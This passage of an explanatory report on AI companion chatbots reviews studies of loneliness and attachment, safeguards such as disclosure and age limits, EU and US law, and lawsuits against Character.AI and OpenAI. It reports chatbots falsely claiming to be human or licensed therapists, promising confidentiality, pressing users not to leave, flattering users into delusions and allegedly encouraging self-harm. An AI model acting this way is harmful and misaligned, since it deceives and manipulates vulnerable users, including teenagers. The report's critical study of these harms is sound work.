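Attachment is not harmful in itself, and there is good evidence that companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. It helped mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

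Some users report much larger benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the app, but such reports are a reason to consider companions' benefits as well as their failures.

The most detailed evidence on attachment over time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a large Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and impersonal. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions, assigned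 at random, for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the 20th session the difference was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants felt sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers regard this pattern in people's ratings as a possible sign of dependence, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that the warmer versions produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 users.

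The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal and emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. Emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help without doing harm. The comparison with people who talked to the AI once is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

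Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the highest one. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period. The typical 2025 model was between the unaltered Llama model and the setting that produced the most attachment.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on their relationships, though a trial of this size could have missed modest effects. De Freitas adds that, four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

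Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had larger and more positive effects on their relationships. This is a correlation, and their scores on a separate measure of social health did not support it.

### What correlations suggest about heavy use

The OpenAI and MIT trial was randomised, but its best-known result is a correlation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required, so this result doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier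 or lonelier people used it more.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who talked to chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company.

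The study is weaker evidence of cause than its length suggests. The researchers measured time spent with people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or people turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The associations were also small, and 63% of the original participants dropped out, although the researchers adjusted for the dropout. *Disrupted Companionship* cites other work in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship. Isolation probably explains at least part of the link between heavy use and low well-being.

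Many teenagers use these products. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. According to De Freitas, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. The trials of loneliness, attachment and social health described above enrolled adults, so they offer no direct evidence about teenagers.

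## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

To prevent harm to users, a company or regulator can make a chatbot identify itself as a machine, restrict its claims to be human, or limit the data the company keeps. It can also stop the chatbot from pressing users to stay, require tests for manipulation before release, or keep children out. Each of these safeguards now exists in some law or product, but there is little evidence of how well they work on real users.

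### Telling users they are talking to a machine

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though the law requires this no more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues. Repeating the notice matters because the first one can scroll out of view. Reuters reported that the "Big sis Billie" chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

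A notice that a chatbot is software can correct a mistaken belief, but most users of companion apps already know this. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew it too, and some still became attached. Knowing that an argument came from an AI may not make it less persuasive either. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. Most people believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded them. Each person read only one message, so the result may not hold for a long relationship with a chatbot.

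Reminding users that a companion is not human could also do harm. Someone who talks to one because they have nobody else may not benefit from hearing this every three hours.

### Limiting claims to be human

A notice on the screen is less useful if the chatbot contradicts it. In *The Ticker Tape* in November 2026, the technology-law scholar Andelka Phillips described asking chatbots on several companion apps whether they were human. One Character.AI persona said she was, and an Oscar Wilde character replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on the app Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another on the same app said it was not quite human. Pi, a general conversational assistant, said it was an AI.

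This was an informal test by one person, so it cannot show how common such answers are. The examples also differ in how likely they are to mislead. Few people will believe they are texting a writer who died in 1900, but a chatbot with an ordinary name and a casual manner is easier to mistake for a person.

False claims about a chatbot's qualifications are dangerous. In a complaint about therapy chatbots on platforms including Character.AI, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted a chatbot that said it had worked in therapy since 1999. California has since barred AI products from implying that their care comes from a licensed health professional.

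There is little evidence on whether banning human-like claims would reduce attachment. The warmer versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues differed from the colder ones in several ways at once, so the effect of such claims cannot be isolated. The main objection to a ban is that many users want a character who stays in role. A narrower rule could require the chatbot to drop the role whenever a user sincerely asks if it is human, although software may not reliably distinguish a sincere question from one asked as part of the story.

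### Collecting less data

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority said the app had no working age check, gave replies unsuitable for children, and had no valid legal basis for using their data. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million over the lack of a legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and the missing age check. It also found faults in the age checks Luka had since added, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

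The order protected Italians' data by cutting off the service, which is hard to do everywhere. A less drastic rule would limit how long a company can keep chats and forbid it to use them for advertising or training. The time limit would make companions less useful, because they could lose details such as a user's bereavement.

Companies' written policies may also have little effect on what users believe, and they cannot protect users who trust a chatbot's promise of privacy instead of reading the policy. The Consumer Federation of America found that the therapy chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms let the companies use the chats for product development and marketing. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes another test, in which a Character.AI "therapist" promised that anything the user shared would stay "just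 between you and me".

### Letting users leave

The simplest remedy for manipulative farewells is for the app to say goodbye. The wellness app Flourish did this in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, so a commercial product can work without such tactics. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions. California requires companion apps to give users they know are minors a reminder to take a break at least once every three hours.

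An early draft of the California law would have required companies to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique associated with gambling machines, but legislators removed that provision. Rules about farewells would also cover only part of the problem, since users often leave without saying goodbye and companies can hold their attention in subtler ways throughout the chat.

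### Testing for manipulation before release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Google DeepMind added the same risk to its own safety framework in 2025. In a December 2025 letter, US state attorneys general objected to chatbots' flattering and delusional replies and asked developers to test for them before release and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to The Epoch Times.

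Such tests can lead to measurable changes in a model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI set the standard and ran the test itself. The test also measured only the model's replies, not what happened to users.

Standard tests can also miss the mistreatment of a few vulnerable users, as they did with the models trained by Williams and colleagues. The Gemini experiments showed that counting a model's manipulative cues does not measure how much influence it has. The EU code also leaves a gap, because it is aimed at the largest models and a companion app can run on a much smaller one.

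### Age limits and sudden losses

In October 2025 Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took effect on 25 November. OpenAI uses software to predict users' ages and offers parental controls, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

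No good public evidence shows how many minors Character.AI's ban kept out, or whether those who left were better off. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky's attorney general described from 2025 chats. The company had added safeguards before Oberoi's test, but a reporter's brief test is weak evidence that they work. Age checks conflict with the aim of collecting less data, because reliable ones may require a face scan or an identity document.

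A sudden limit could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Replika removed erotic roleplay in the same month as the Italian order, and many users grieved. A gradual reduction like Character.AI's gives users time to adjust, and advance notice or a chance to save old conversations might also help. No trial has compared these approaches. Companies have reason to plan a withdrawal carefully, but the risk of distress is a weak argument for keeping a harmful feature, since users' attachment will usually deepen if the company waits.

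### What the law requires in December 2026

The table lists the main measures in the EU and the US. A company that breaks either EU article faces the higher of the two amounts shown.

| Measure | What it requires | Who enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation, deception or exploitation of vulnerability that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Manipulation that causes lesser harm |
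| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Repeated reminders, and any limit on emotional attachment |
| California's SB 243 | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, a procedure for suicidal users, and break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Emotional pressure on adults, and minors whose age the company does not know |
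| New York's companion law | Notices that the user is not talking to a human, and a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Special protection for minors, and a right for users to sue |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies must report how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and use personal data | The commission | Any rule about how chatbots behave |

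Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to banning the conduct described in this report, but it applies only if a company uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The conduct must also be intended to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

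Under these conditions, a chatbot that gains another minute of conversation by pleading with a user would probably not break the law, but one that exploits an older person's confusion to obtain their savings might. Cases between these are harder to judge, such as a companion that gradually replaces a user's friends. The Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot was likely to cause it.

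The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI does not require an intention to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to. This partly closes the gap left by definitions that require deliberate manipulation, although the guidelines do not bind courts.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, and the Article 50 duty to identify chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change either date.

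The California and New York laws focus on disclosure and users in crisis. Both states define companions partly by their ability to simulate a continuing relationship, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. New York's definition also requires a chatbot to ask unprompted questions about emotions, so it might not cover a companion that only responds to what users bring up. The federal inquiry, which began in September 2025, covers Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It could give outsiders their first detailed view of how these companies tune chatbots for engagement, but only if the commission publishes what it learns.

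### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American companies face few specific rules, and much of the pressure on them has come from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

Garcia alleged that the company used an emotionally manipulative, human-like chatbot to draw her son into a sexually exploitative relationship, and that it reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She said the app presented itself as a real person and a lover. Her claims included defective design, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

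Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. In its motion, reproduced in part by George Mason University (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars claims over harmful speech, as courts had held for music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service like Character.AI.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On this reasoning, a missing age check could count as a defect, but a character's opinions could not. Whether a chatbot's repeated declarations of love could count is less clear, because they are both a design choice and a form of expression.

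On free speech, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. But she found the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. She also let the claims against Google proceed but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Lawyers at the free-speech organisation FIRE call the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. If a court can treat a conversation as a defective product, they have reason to worry that other media could face similar claims. The distinction between design and ideas is meant to prevent this, but no trial tested it.

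When the judge ruled in May 2025, she had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case in October. No court therefore decided whether Character.AI had manipulated Sewell Setzer or caused his death.

### What happens to the chats when a company fails

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Its users' conversations then became part of a sale. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but the draft sale contract omitted all of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

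On 2 December the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move to the buyer so that users could keep their characters, but under-18s' accounts and data would not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

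Excluding minors' accounts from the sale may not remove everything the company learned from them, because the buyer would also receive the AI models. The company trains its models on conversations, and Jones points out that a model can retain personal information after its owner deletes the original chats. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Destroying Character.AI's models would protect privacy more fully, but it could also take away characters that adult users are attached to.

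### Raine, delusions and the state lawsuits

Makers of general-purpose chatbots face similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They blamed design choices that they said fostered dependence.

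According to Lawler in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, OpenAI denied liability and attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI said the chats quoted in the lawsuit needed more context, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is correct, it does not settle whether the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still be the reason someone does not call it.

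Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The proposed explanation is that a chatbot trained to please will agree with a user's false belief and elaborate on it, whereas a friend might object. According to the Morristown Minute, the December 2025 letter from the attorneys general cited hospitalisations for psychosis and a murder-suicide.

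These cases are serious, but they cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, because people who are becoming ill may also seek out a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them were already ill.

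Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and build dependence. Arizona claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

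These allegations closely match the risk that Weidinger and colleagues described in 2021. But the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so as evidence they are closer to one set of claims than to eight independent investigations.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, including safeguards against self-harm and sexual content, and reminders to take breaks. Levy reports that the company said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures suggest that heavy emotional use is not typical, but they don't refute the states' claims about the minority who do use it that way, because an average can stay low while a few teenagers talk to the chatbot for hours.
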